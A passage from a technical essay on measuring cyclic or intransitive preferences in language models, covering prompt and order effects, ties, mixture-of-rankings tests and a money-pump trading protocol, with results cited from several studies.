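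The overall score may stay the same even when relabeling the options changes individual answers. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the relabeling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Similarly, two labeling schemes could produce the same number of cycles but with different items in them, and a tester who compared only the totals would miss the difference.

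### Wording

Changing a prompt's wording can change which feature of the items affects the model's choice. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) suggests that a model asked which item it would pick first, rather than which it likes better, might lean toward items that come earlier in the alphabet. Usually, though, the researchers saw no obvious reason for a particular prompt's effect.

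If the tester uses the same wording for every pair, a bias toward alphabetical order produces an alphabetical ranking, which has no cycles. But if the tester uses one wording for some pairs and another for the rest, the combined answers can form a cycle even when each wording alone would give a consistent ranking. The tester should therefore use each wording on every pair.

Wording can also change the number of cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked about the same portfolios in three ways and corrected for option order each time. For Gemma 2 9B, about 1.5% of scored triples formed a cycle with the main prompt, compared with 11% when the prompt replaced "options" with "comparing" and "choose" with "select". For Qwen 3 14B, the same change reduced the share from 1.7% to zero.

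Larger models may be steadier when the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions, using ten paraphrases of each phrase that expressed a value. The models changed their decisions no more often after a paraphrase than when they saw the original text again. But they changed them far more often when the researchers reversed the values, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment.

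Retests like these give the tester a baseline, and only changes in choices beyond it count as an effect of wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses paraphrases as the baseline for stronger changes in wording. Retelling a situation in language that reflects a particular value changed 21 more choices per hundred than plain paraphrasing did, while a more vivid retelling had almost no extra effect.

The money version of the test uses yes-or-no offers, and some models favor one answer whatever the question. It therefore needs another control, which is to ask about each trade in two opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then the opposite, for example whether it was a mistake. Some models answered No to most questions of both kinds. Such a model would seem to turn down a trade when asked "Do you accept?" and to take it when asked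 "Do you refuse?"

### Roles and tasks

Testers often give the model a role, such as a professional comedian who compares jokes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had models judge cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They expected these roles to agree about a letter's quality, but the role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions studied.

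The task around a question has a similar effect. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They made 300 comparisons, each between two tasks for one model and one question, and the model's ranking of 15 countries changed significantly in 37% of them. In a second experiment, they estimated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. The median exchange rate differed between tasks by a factor of 2.47. A cycle that combines exchange rates from different tasks could therefore have a negative cost even if the model were consistent within each task.

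Roles affect some models much more than others. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models as they advised someone, acted for themselves, chose on a person's behalf or judged another person's behavior. The most sensitive model shifted 6.5 times as much as the least sensitive on one scale of values and 5.3 times as much on the other. A tester therefore can't assume that the effect measured on one model applies to another. It is safer to fix the role for a whole search and then repeat the search under other roles.

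### Earlier answers in the same conversation

A model processes its previous answers along with the next question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured the influence of those answers in 22 open models. Armstrong inserted a Yes or No as the model's own answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and recorded how this changed the log-odds of Yes on a different question about chess. The Yes and No conversations differed only in that token, so it caused any difference in the second answer.

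The inserted answer shifted later answers in every model, though not always in the same direction. Armstrong traced the effect to one pattern in each model's internal activity, and removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. In one small Qwen model, changing the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a conversation) reversed how the model's internal circuit responded to the pattern.

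Earlier answers might therefore hide a cycle by making later choices more consistent with them, or create one by making later choices less consistent. Armstrong's questions had yes-or-no answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for choices between two items. Asking each question in a separate conversation removes this influence.

### Forced answers

A model that is indifferent between two items must still pick one if the instructions require a choice, and a small cue such as position can decide which. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered 12 models two identical portfolios labeled A and B. An indifferent model with no order effect would split its choices evenly, but nine of the 12 averaged a split more lopsided than 95–5. Such consistent answers are hard to recognize as indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the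 same point about people, since a forced comparison records a clear judgement and a reluctant one identically.

Khan and colleagues tested whether forced answers could explain a well-known 2025 result from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries in pairs, in both directions, on two scales. The four-point scale made the model lean one way or the other, while the five-point scale added a middle option for "no preference". GPT-4o showed a hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale but chose the middle option in every comparison on the five-point scale.

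This shows that the hierarchy depended on removing the neutral answer. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since it may have learned to avoid ranking nationalities and might still favor some of them when it has to choose.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral. Rankings based only on the remaining choices matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas better than rankings from forced comparisons of the values did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced comparisons had mixed real priorities with arbitrary ones. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so almost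 every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

A neutral option doesn't always reveal indifference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% when comparing them directly. They tended to favor responses with an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone. A tester who suspects such false preferences can also ask for separate scores.

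Treating forced answers as random noise is also unsafe. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models questions that the prompt didn't give enough information to answer. When it removed the "uncertain" option, almost all of the "uncertain" answers became "yes" instead of splitting between "yes" and "no".

### How ties enter the graph

If a model usually answers "equal" for a pair of items, the tester should add the usual zero-cost links for a tie to the preference graph. If it usually answers "depends", the tester should leave both links out, because that answer isn't evidence that the model would accept either swap.

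When the answers to a pair are mixed, the rule for counting neutral answers can change the cost considerably. Suppose a model picks B eight times, picks A twice and says "equal" ten times. Dropping the neutral answers gives B a win rate of 80% and log-odds of 1.39. Counting each one as half a win for A and half for B gives 65% and 0.62. Dropping them is especially risky when few decisive answers remain, because one vote for B and 19 neutral answers would count as a 100% majority. The tester should set a minimum number of decisive answers before looking at the results.

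Zero-cost links (ties) can also create negative-cost loops. Suppose a model prefers higher salaries but calls two salaries equal if they differ by less than $500. It treats $50,400 as equal to both $50,000 and $50,800, but it prefers $50,800 to $50,000. The loop from $50,000 up to $50,800 and back down through $50,400 costs −1 + 0 + 0 = −1. A trader could profit from this loop if the model accepts swaps between "equal" salaries, but the loop exists only because the model ignores small differences. Loops that contain ties therefore belong in a separate list from loops made up entirely of strict preferences.

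### Whether prompt-dependent cycles count

A model can answer consistently under each of two wordings but form a cycle when the tester combines the answers. Khan and colleagues would regard such a cycle as a product of the test, since they describe models' answers as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and warn against treating the effects of a test's design as properties of the model.

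Andrews, by contrast, proposes that the tester write a formal choice problem, describe it in several ways and analyze the responses together. Any violation that arises from the different descriptions counts against the model. But Andrews would fix one role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model should give the same judgements in different roles.

Andrews's standard is better for assessing whether a model can be exploited, because a trader can choose the wording and the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option has no preference among the items, but a trader could still steer its choices by listing the desired item first. If the goal is to learn how the model ranks the items, a cycle that appears only across wordings is evidence that the model has no single ranking, not that its ranking is cyclic.

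Whether a changed answer is inconsistent depends largely on whether the two prompts describe the same choice. Reversing the order in which two hotel rooms are listed should not affect the answer. But retelling a dilemma in language that favors one value may add information, and a model might reasonably name a different country as having "better vibes" in a news article than in a video script.

### What to report

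The tester can let readers apply either standard by reporting three results:

1. The cycles within each fixed combination of prompt and order.
2. The cycles after pooling all the combinations.
3. The number of cycles that appear, in the same direction, in every combination.

The table applies this rule to four choosers. In the first order, the tester shows A/B, B/C and C/A, and in the second, the tester reverses each pair.

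| Chooser | First order | Second order | Pooled | Cycles in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | Cycle | Cycle in the opposite direction | Even splits | 0 |
| Ranks A over B over C | No cycle | No cycle | No cycle | 0 |
| Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | Cycle | Same cycle | Cycle | 1 |
| Is indifferent, with the uneven order effects described above | Cycle | Even splits | Cycle | 0 |

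The pooled result alone does not distinguish the last two choosers, and pooling different prompts can create cycles as well as hide them. Results from a single order are no more reliable. Wasson and colleagues tested 30 sets of moral choices, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of them.

Two orders, two ways of assigning labels and three wordings make 12 combinations. For 20 items, reading token probabilities once per combination takes 2,280 queries, while sampling 20 answers per combination would take 45,600. On a limited budget, varying the order is more useful than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing some of GPT-4's repeated samples with samples in other orders raised its agreement score slightly, from 60.9% to 62.5%, at the same cost.

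Requiring a cycle to appear in all 12 combinations is strict. With 100 answers per link, a cycle of three 70% majorities has about a 98% chance of passing the retest in one combination, but only about a 78% chance of passing in all 12. The tester should also report how many combinations each cycle passed in, so that readers can distinguish a cycle that passed in 11 from one that passed in only one.

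## Whether a mixture of consistent rankings explains the cycles

A cycle that persists across larger samples, both option orders and several wordings can still come from consistent rankings. This happens when the model has more than one ranking and draws a different one each time it answers.

Suppose a chooser has three rankings, listed here from best to worst, and draws one of them with equal probability for every question.

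| Ranking drawn | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (two thirds) | B (two thirds) | C (two thirds) |

The chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although each ranking it uses is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785, and Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. With log-odds costs, each link has a cost of −0.693, and the whole loop has a cost of −2.08. Collecting more answers only increases confidence that the cycle exists.

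### How strong a mixture's cycle can be

In a strict ranking, the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" cannot all be true. They cannot all be false either, since the ranking would then be a cycle in the opposite direction. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. If the chooser draws ranking r with probability w_r, and t_r is the number of these statements that r makes true, then

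P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = Σ w_r t_r ≤ 2.

If a mixture of consistent rankings produces a loop of three choices, the three majorities sum to at most 2. Condorcet's chooser reaches this limit. Three 90% majorities sum to 2.7, so no mixture can produce that loop. A loop of three 60% majorities can always come from some mixture, because they sum to 1.8. The limit therefore rules out mixtures only for strong cycles.

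For a loop of n items, the same argument gives a limit of n − 1. A mixture can therefore produce a cycle of four items with 75% majorities, or of ten items with 90% majorities.

A set of choices can exceed the limit without containing a cycle. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only 60% of the time and C over A the other 40%. The majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so a mixture would have to pick A over C every time. The tester therefore needs to check separately for majority cycles and for whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choices, because a model can pass either test and fail the other.

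### Adding the check to the search

When the search returns a loop, the tester adds up the choice rates in the loop's direction and compares the total with n − 1. The tester can also check every set of three items in both directions to look for violations the search did not return. Twenty items have 1,140 such sets.

If the tester has measured every pair and all the three-item loops pass, all longer loops pass too. We can show this by giving each step from i to j a penalty equal to the rate at which the model picks i over j, which is the rate at which it would refuse the swap. The limit then requires the penalties around a loop to total at least 1. If every three-item loop meets it, the penalty for going directly from i to k is never more than the total for going through j. We can therefore remove items from any longer loop, without raising its total, until only two remain. The penalties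 for swapping i for j and back always total 1, so the longer loop's total must be at least 1.

For up to five items, passing these checks also proves that some mixture fits. Larger sets must also meet other conditions. Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 possible rankings of their seven items and used linear programming to look for weights that reproduced every choice rate. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings, so a tester with a large set might test seven items at a time. If any group of seven fails, no mixture fits the whole set, but even if every group passes, there may not be a mixture that does.

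The test needs a margin for error because the answers are sampled. With 100 new answers for each link in a three-item loop, a mixture of consistent rankings has at most about a 5% chance of giving 214 or more of the 300 answers in the loop's direction. A cycle with a true rate of 75% on each link would reach 214 about 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 70% only about a third of the time.

Studies of people also allow for error. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses a statistical test whenever someone's observed rates break the limit, instead of counting the person as inconsistent. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalyzed that study's data on 30 people choosing among five lotteries and compared how well different models predicted each person's answers.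 The best model was a changing ranking with no errors for six people, a single ranking with errors for eight, and a model that allowed intransitive preferences for seven. The evidence for the other nine was inconclusive. The original study had classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive.

### Evidence that models use several rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that mixtures of consistent rankings explain much of the intransitivity in language models' answers. Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators, so they may absorb several points of view.

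The researchers tested seven open models on four tasks. Depending on the task, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair under four prompts and in both orders.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the items by their average win rate. They then took every set of three items i, j and k in that order and calculated the strong-transitivity deficit,

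max(0, max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik),

where p_ij is the rate at which the model picks i over j. For example, if i beats j 70% of the time, j beats k 80% of the time and i beats k only 65% of the time, the deficit is 15 percentage points. They averaged this over all the sets and compared it with the average in 1,000 simulations of a consistent chooser, whose choice rates came from a curve fitted to the model's own answers.

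The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Combining answers to different prompts could have caused this result, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. For every model and task they report, the deficit exceeded the simulated average in all eight. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

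### What the tests rule out

Holding the option order fixed keeps its effect constant but does not remove it. Suppose a consistent model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. If A always comes before B and C, and B before C, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 62% of the time. This is a majority cycle, although the model has one ranking and the same order effect for every pair. Reversing every pair or combining the two orders removes the cycle. The main test combines both orders, so it avoids this problem, but it also combines the prompts.

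Option labels are another possible cause. The published algorithm draws two label letters for each pair and reuses them in all eight combinations. If a model favors some letters, the labels could distort a pair's comparison every time. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels but report controls only for prompt and order.

The simulated chooser also represents only one kind of consistent chooser, with a single score for each item and independent errors that have the same distribution for every item. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that stochastic transitivity follows from these two assumptions about the errors. A model with one ranking can violate strong transitivity if it judges some items less reliably than others, as in the earlier hotel example, or if it compares similar items more reliably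 than dissimilar ones. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a family of such choosers, in which each item has one value but the reliability of a choice also depends on the pair. They satisfy moderate transitivity but not always strong transitivity.

Chawla and colleagues limit their claim to independent, identically distributed errors when they report the test, but in their conclusion they say more broadly that no single ordering can explain the choices. Even the narrower claim depends on an approximation. The fitted curve uses gaps in average win rate instead of gaps in score, and the two correspond closely only when the scores are close together.

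### The fitted mixtures

To look for several rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. In this mixture, the chooser draws one component for each answer. With a probability that depends on the component, it then flips a fair coin to decide. Otherwise, it chooses according to the component's scores.

The table shows the effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), where π_k is the share of answers that come from component k. Two equal components give 2.0, and a 90–10 split gives 1.4. Asterisks mark fits that did not meet the researchers' standard for reliability.

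| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Some components are easy to interpret. People's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to favor protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, tended to favor protecting doctors and executives, and the third was smaller. Gemma 4 31B's answers had a single component, which resembled the largest human one.

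On factual questions, the components look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third by population in two components and 41st in the largest component.

The fitted mixture does not explain the inconsistency in nine of the 28 fits, where one component had nearly all the weight but the model had still failed the strong-transitivity test on that task. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest case, with one component and a median excess deficit of 7.7 percentage points.

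The components are also uncertain, because choice rates often do not identify a unique mixture. An equal mix of the rankings ABC and CBA gives 50% for every pair, but so does an equal mix of ACB and BCA, or choosing by coin flip. The method relies on its assumptions about the shape of each component to choose among such explanations. In the researchers' simulations, it recovered mixtures of five components less accurately than mixtures of fewer, so counts near five are the least trustworthy.

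The researchers fitted the mixtures to answers from all eight combinations of prompt and order, so a component might also represent the effect of a prompt. For example, a model could use one ranking of jokes when playing a comedian and another when it has no role. The mixture fitted to the combined data would then have two components, even if the model never changed its ranking under a given prompt.

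### Predicting comparisons the fit had not seen

A model with more components will usually fit the data better, even if the extra components are meaningless. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers for each group using only the answers for the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, whether or not the single model included coin flips.

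The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to fits that had close to one component. But they also report several components for four of the seven models on city populations and for five on jokes, so in those cases the extra components apparently added little predictive power.

The comparison shows that a single Bradley–Terry model is often inadequate, but not that a mixture is the right replacement. The researchers mention correlated errors and comparisons along several dimensions as other explanations for intransitive choices, but did not include either in the comparison. They also don't report whether any loops exceed the limit of 2, which would contradict the fitted model because each Bradley–Terry component is itself a mixture of rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes*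 (2015) cites a general result from 1960 that choosing the item with the higher randomly varying value is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. Uncertainty about each item's value is therefore enough to produce a mixture, even without several distinct outlooks.

### An exact test on moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested the limit directly. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being, which make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote up each pair at six levels of severity, presented it in both orders, and read the choice rates from token probabilities. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice rates for each model.

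The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each of three tests. A set passes the first if the majority choices fit a single ranking. It passes the second if the choices also agree with that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. It passes the third if some mixture of rankings reproduces all 21 pairwise choice rates.

| Model | Majority ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
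| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single majority ranking. None of the 24 sets with majority cycles fit a mixture, which seems to be strong evidence that mixtures don't cause the cycles.

However, the mixture test is exact, so very small deviations can count as failures. Suppose a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% of the time and A over C 99% of the time. The probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.01 = 2.008. This exceeds the limit of 2, so the model fails, although its answers would almost always fit the ranking A, B, C. In the real results, at least three sets failed the mixture test even though the model's choices matched one ranking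 at least 90% of the time on every pair. In such a set, no three-item loop can exceed the limit by more than 0.1.

The software allowed for some rounding error, but the paper does not give the tolerance or report how far each set was from fitting a mixture. The 47 failures therefore include some near misses and may include large violations. The failures among the 24 sets with cycles are also hard to interpret, because a deviation in any of the 21 pairs, including pairs outside the cycle, is enough to fail. Reporting the largest excess over the limit, and which items cause it, would be more informative than a pass or fail.

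The order effects described earlier were sometimes large. At one level of severity, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other.

### Pooling can create cycles or hide them

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 rates for every pair, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test, and Llama 4 failed. Gemini's averaged rates fit a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets of rates did.

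Pooling sets by averaging can turn failures of the mixture test into a pass, but it can never turn sets that all pass into a failure, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. With majority rankings, pooling can change the result in either direction. The table gives an example of each.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 90% | 60% | 10% | Ranking A, B, C |
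| Prompt 2 | 20% | 90% | 100% | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average of 1 and 2 | 55% | 75% | 55% | Cycle |
| Prompt 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% | Cycle |
| Prompt 4 | 80% | 80% | 10% | Ranking A, B, C |
| Average of 3 and 4 | 75% | 75% | 40% | Ranking A, B, C |

The first example comes from Wasson and colleagues. In the second, the rates for prompt 3 sum to 2.1, which no mixture can produce, but the average rates sum to only 1.9. Pooling hides both the cycle and the violation of the limit.

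Wasson and colleagues call the consistency of the pooled data an artifact and say that the pooled rankings matched none of the separate sets. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders at the fourth level of severity. The researchers averaged over order, which is a standard way to reduce order effects, and at the same time over severity, which combines judgements about different acts. Without separate results, it isn't clear how much of the apparent consistency came from each.

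A tester should therefore correct for order effects, then run the mixture check within each prompt before pooling prompts. If only the pooled answers fit a mixture, the mixture describes the model's behavior across prompts but not its answers to any single prompt.

### Why the studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues ask whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether any mixture reproduces the rates almost exactly. The two studies seem to disagree about mixtures, but both can be right because a mixture can improve predictions without matching the rates that closely.

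The two studies also used different data. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures only to answers pooled across prompts and orders, whereas most of the failures in the other study come from single prompts in a single order. After pooling, mixtures fit the answers well in both studies.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) read token probabilities from 20 open models choosing among sets of five gambles, and averaged the two orders before testing. A mixture of consistent rankings fit 91% of the sets when the prompts gave the chances of winning as percentages and 87% when they gave them as fractions. Because all three authors also worked on the moral study, these results suggest that the method matters more than the research team.

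Much of this success probably came from weak preferences. Rates near 50% pass the mixture test automatically, and after averaging, almost no model had a set that passed the stricter tests of decisive choice. Raising the temperature, which moves every rate toward 50%, also increased the number of sets that fit a mixture. For example, suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 92% of the time each, and A over C 73% of the time. Its rates around the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) sum to 2.12, so it fails. Doubling the temperature changes the rates to 78%, 78% and 62%, and the sum to 1.93, so the model passes even though its underlying scores haven't changed.

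Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read the first token, so the models made no random choice before answering. A mixture can summarize their choice rates, but the models do not literally draw a ranking and then apply it. A model that reasons first could come closer to doing this if its randomly sampled reasoning sometimes emphasizes one value and sometimes another. The fitted mixtures only weakly support this idea. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had more than one component on every task, but so did Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage.

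The two main studies share no models and use different tasks. Running both tests on the same answers, within each prompt and with reasoning on and off, would show which of these differences matter.

### Whether a trader can exploit a mixture

A trader can profit from Condorcet's chooser if the chooser redraws its ranking at every offer. Suppose the chooser starts with A and values its top item at $2, its middle item at $1 and its bottom item at $0. The trader offers C in exchange for A and 90 cents. Two of the three rankings put C one place above A, so the chooser accepts two thirds of the time. If it refuses, the trader repeats the offer. The trader then trades it B for C and then A for B on the same terms. Getting back to A takes 4.5 offers on average and costs the chooser $2.70.

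Whether the price version of the search finds this loop depends on how the tester summarizes the answers. For each swap, the chooser would pay $1 under two of its rankings and would need to be paid $2 under the other. The average premium is therefore zero, so the loop's cost is 0. The median premium is $1, so the cost is −3. The highest price the chooser accepts under every ranking is −$2, so the cost is +6. The trader profits because it earns money when the chooser accepts a swap and loses nothing when the chooser refuses.

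The trader can profit from repeated offers even without a majority cycle. If a chooser randomly draws one of two rankings for each offer, one with A on top and one with B, it will sometimes pay to swap A for B and later pay to swap back. With a 50–50 split, it accepts half of all offers. If it prefers B to A 90% of the time, the trader needs about 11 offers on average to complete both swaps, so the chooser pays on about 18% of them. A loss from repeated offers is therefore evidence of changeable choices, but not necessarily of cyclic preferences.

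If the chooser instead draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole conversation, the trader can't complete the loop. With the ranking B, C, A, the chooser pays to move from A to C and from C to B, then refuses to trade B for A. It has paid $1.80 for an improvement it values at $2. But if the chooser keeps its items and money between conversations and draws a new ranking in each one, the trader can continue the loop in a later conversation.

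An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that seeing its earlier choices does not help a model keep to one ranking. They gave 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. The average number of sets that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30, and the number that fit a majority ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1. The models were open, with at most 27 billion parameters, and they chose between gambles without owning or paying for anything.

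## Offering the trades to see whether the model pays

A cycle that has passed every check so far is still a set of answers to separate questions. It predicts that the model will lose money if a trader offers the swaps one after another, but the prediction can fail. The questions only described the items, whereas in a trade the model already holds one of them and its balance changes with every swap. If all the trades take place in one conversation, the model also sees its earlier trades.

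The form of the question matters too. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a direct choice between gambles may emphasize the chance of winning, while a request for a selling price may emphasize the size of the prize. A model whose choices and prices disagree in this way could have a cycle in its choices but none in its payments.

### A trading protocol

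The tester can check the prediction as follows:

1. Choose the loops, prices and stopping rules before the first trade.
2. Tell the model that it manages one item and $100 for a user, who will keep whatever is left. Start equal numbers of runs from each item in the loop.
3. Offer the next swap in the loop and ask for a yes or a no. In half the runs, ask whether to swap, and in the other half, ask whether to keep the current item.
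4. If the model swaps, update its item and balance. If it refuses, end the run.
5. Stop after ten laps if the model has not refused.
6. Record the number of completed laps, the money lost and the swap at which the run ended.

The model in the Bellman–Ford example loses $1 a lap if it pays its limits of $3 and $2 and then accepts $4. The tester improves each offer on the model's limit by less than the break-even fee of 33⅓ cents. With a margin of 20 cents, the model pays $2.80 and $1.80, then receives $4.20. It should accept all three offers, losing 40 cents a lap.

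A loop found from plain choices or log-odds has no prices attached, so the tester can charge the same fee for every swap and repeat the test with different fees, such as 10 cents, $1 and $5.

Only completed laps count as losses, because a model that pays $2.80 to swap A for B and then stops has an item it values more. The run ends at the first refusal because a trader who keeps repeating an offer can profit from a model whose choices vary, even if the model has no cycle.

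Ten laps is a demanding target, because a model that accepts each offer 90% of the time, independently, will complete the first lap in 73% of runs but all ten in only 4%. The share of runs with a completed first lap is therefore a better measure. That share is 34% for a model that accepts 70% of offers and 12.5% for one that accepts half. The tester needs about 60 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

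Each loop also needs a control: a loop that the model should refuse, with the same number of swaps and the same loss per lap. The same items in reverse order work well. In the example, the model should complete the reverse loop only if it comes out $6 ahead. If the tester sets prices so that the model would lose 40 cents a lap, at least one offer must be more than $2 worse than the model's limit. A second control can use three items that the model ranks and prices consistently.

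Two single offers help interpret refusals. The model should pay the usual fee for a clearly better item and refuse to pay it for a clearly worse one. If it refuses both, it may distrust the trader, as some models did when Cedro and colleagues offered them free money.

### Fresh conversations and one continuous conversation

The tester should run each series in two ways. In the first, the tester makes each offer in a new conversation and tells the model only its current item and balance. In the second, the tester makes all the offers in one conversation.

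Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that this can make a large difference to a related kind of consistency. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching a given score on a review site, and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes must occur, and a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 50%. At those prices, it would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1.

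When the researchers asked for each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for the probabilities in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers calculated the bets from the stated probabilities and did not offer them to the models.

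Preferences may not behave the same way. When Song and colleagues showed 12 small open models their earlier choices between gambles, the models became less consistent. A tester who finds a difference between the two kinds of run can add a third, in which each fresh conversation includes a written list of past trades. This shows whether the list is enough to change the model's behavior or whether the original exchange is needed.

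The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern. The model "pays" if it completes laps more often than chance and random acceptance would explain.

| Fresh conversations | One conversation | Control loops | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | Refuses | A trader can exploit the cycle even when the model sees its past trades |
| Pays | Stops | Refuses | A trader can exploit the cycle only by starting new conversations |
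| Stops | Pays | Refuses | Seeing earlier trades leads the model into the loss |
| Stops | Stops | Refuses | The cycle in the answers does not carry over to trades at these prices |
| Pays | Pays | Pays | The model accepts most offers, so the losses are not evidence of a cycle |

Where a run ends can also suggest why it ended. If the model nearly always refuses the same swap, even in fresh conversations, the preference inferred from the original answers was probably wrong for that swap. If it completes one lap in a continuous conversation and then stops, it may have detected that it was back where it started.

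### Foresight

An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can avoid the loss despite having cyclic preferences. Suppose it starts with A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. The trader will offer three swaps, each for a small fee, and a refusal ends the series. The agent can reason backwards that if it held C, it would take the last swap and end with A. Accepting the second swap therefore means ending with A, so it will refuse, because it prefers B. Accepting the first swap then means ending with B, which it prefers to A, so it accepts. The pump fails because the agent pays only one fee and gets an item it likes better. In longer loops, the same reasoning can lead an agent to refuse the first swap.

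*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but argues that other pumps still work. In one, devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, a persistent trader still makes three offers, but a refusal no longer ends the series. Each offer is for the item that follows the agent's current one in the cycle.

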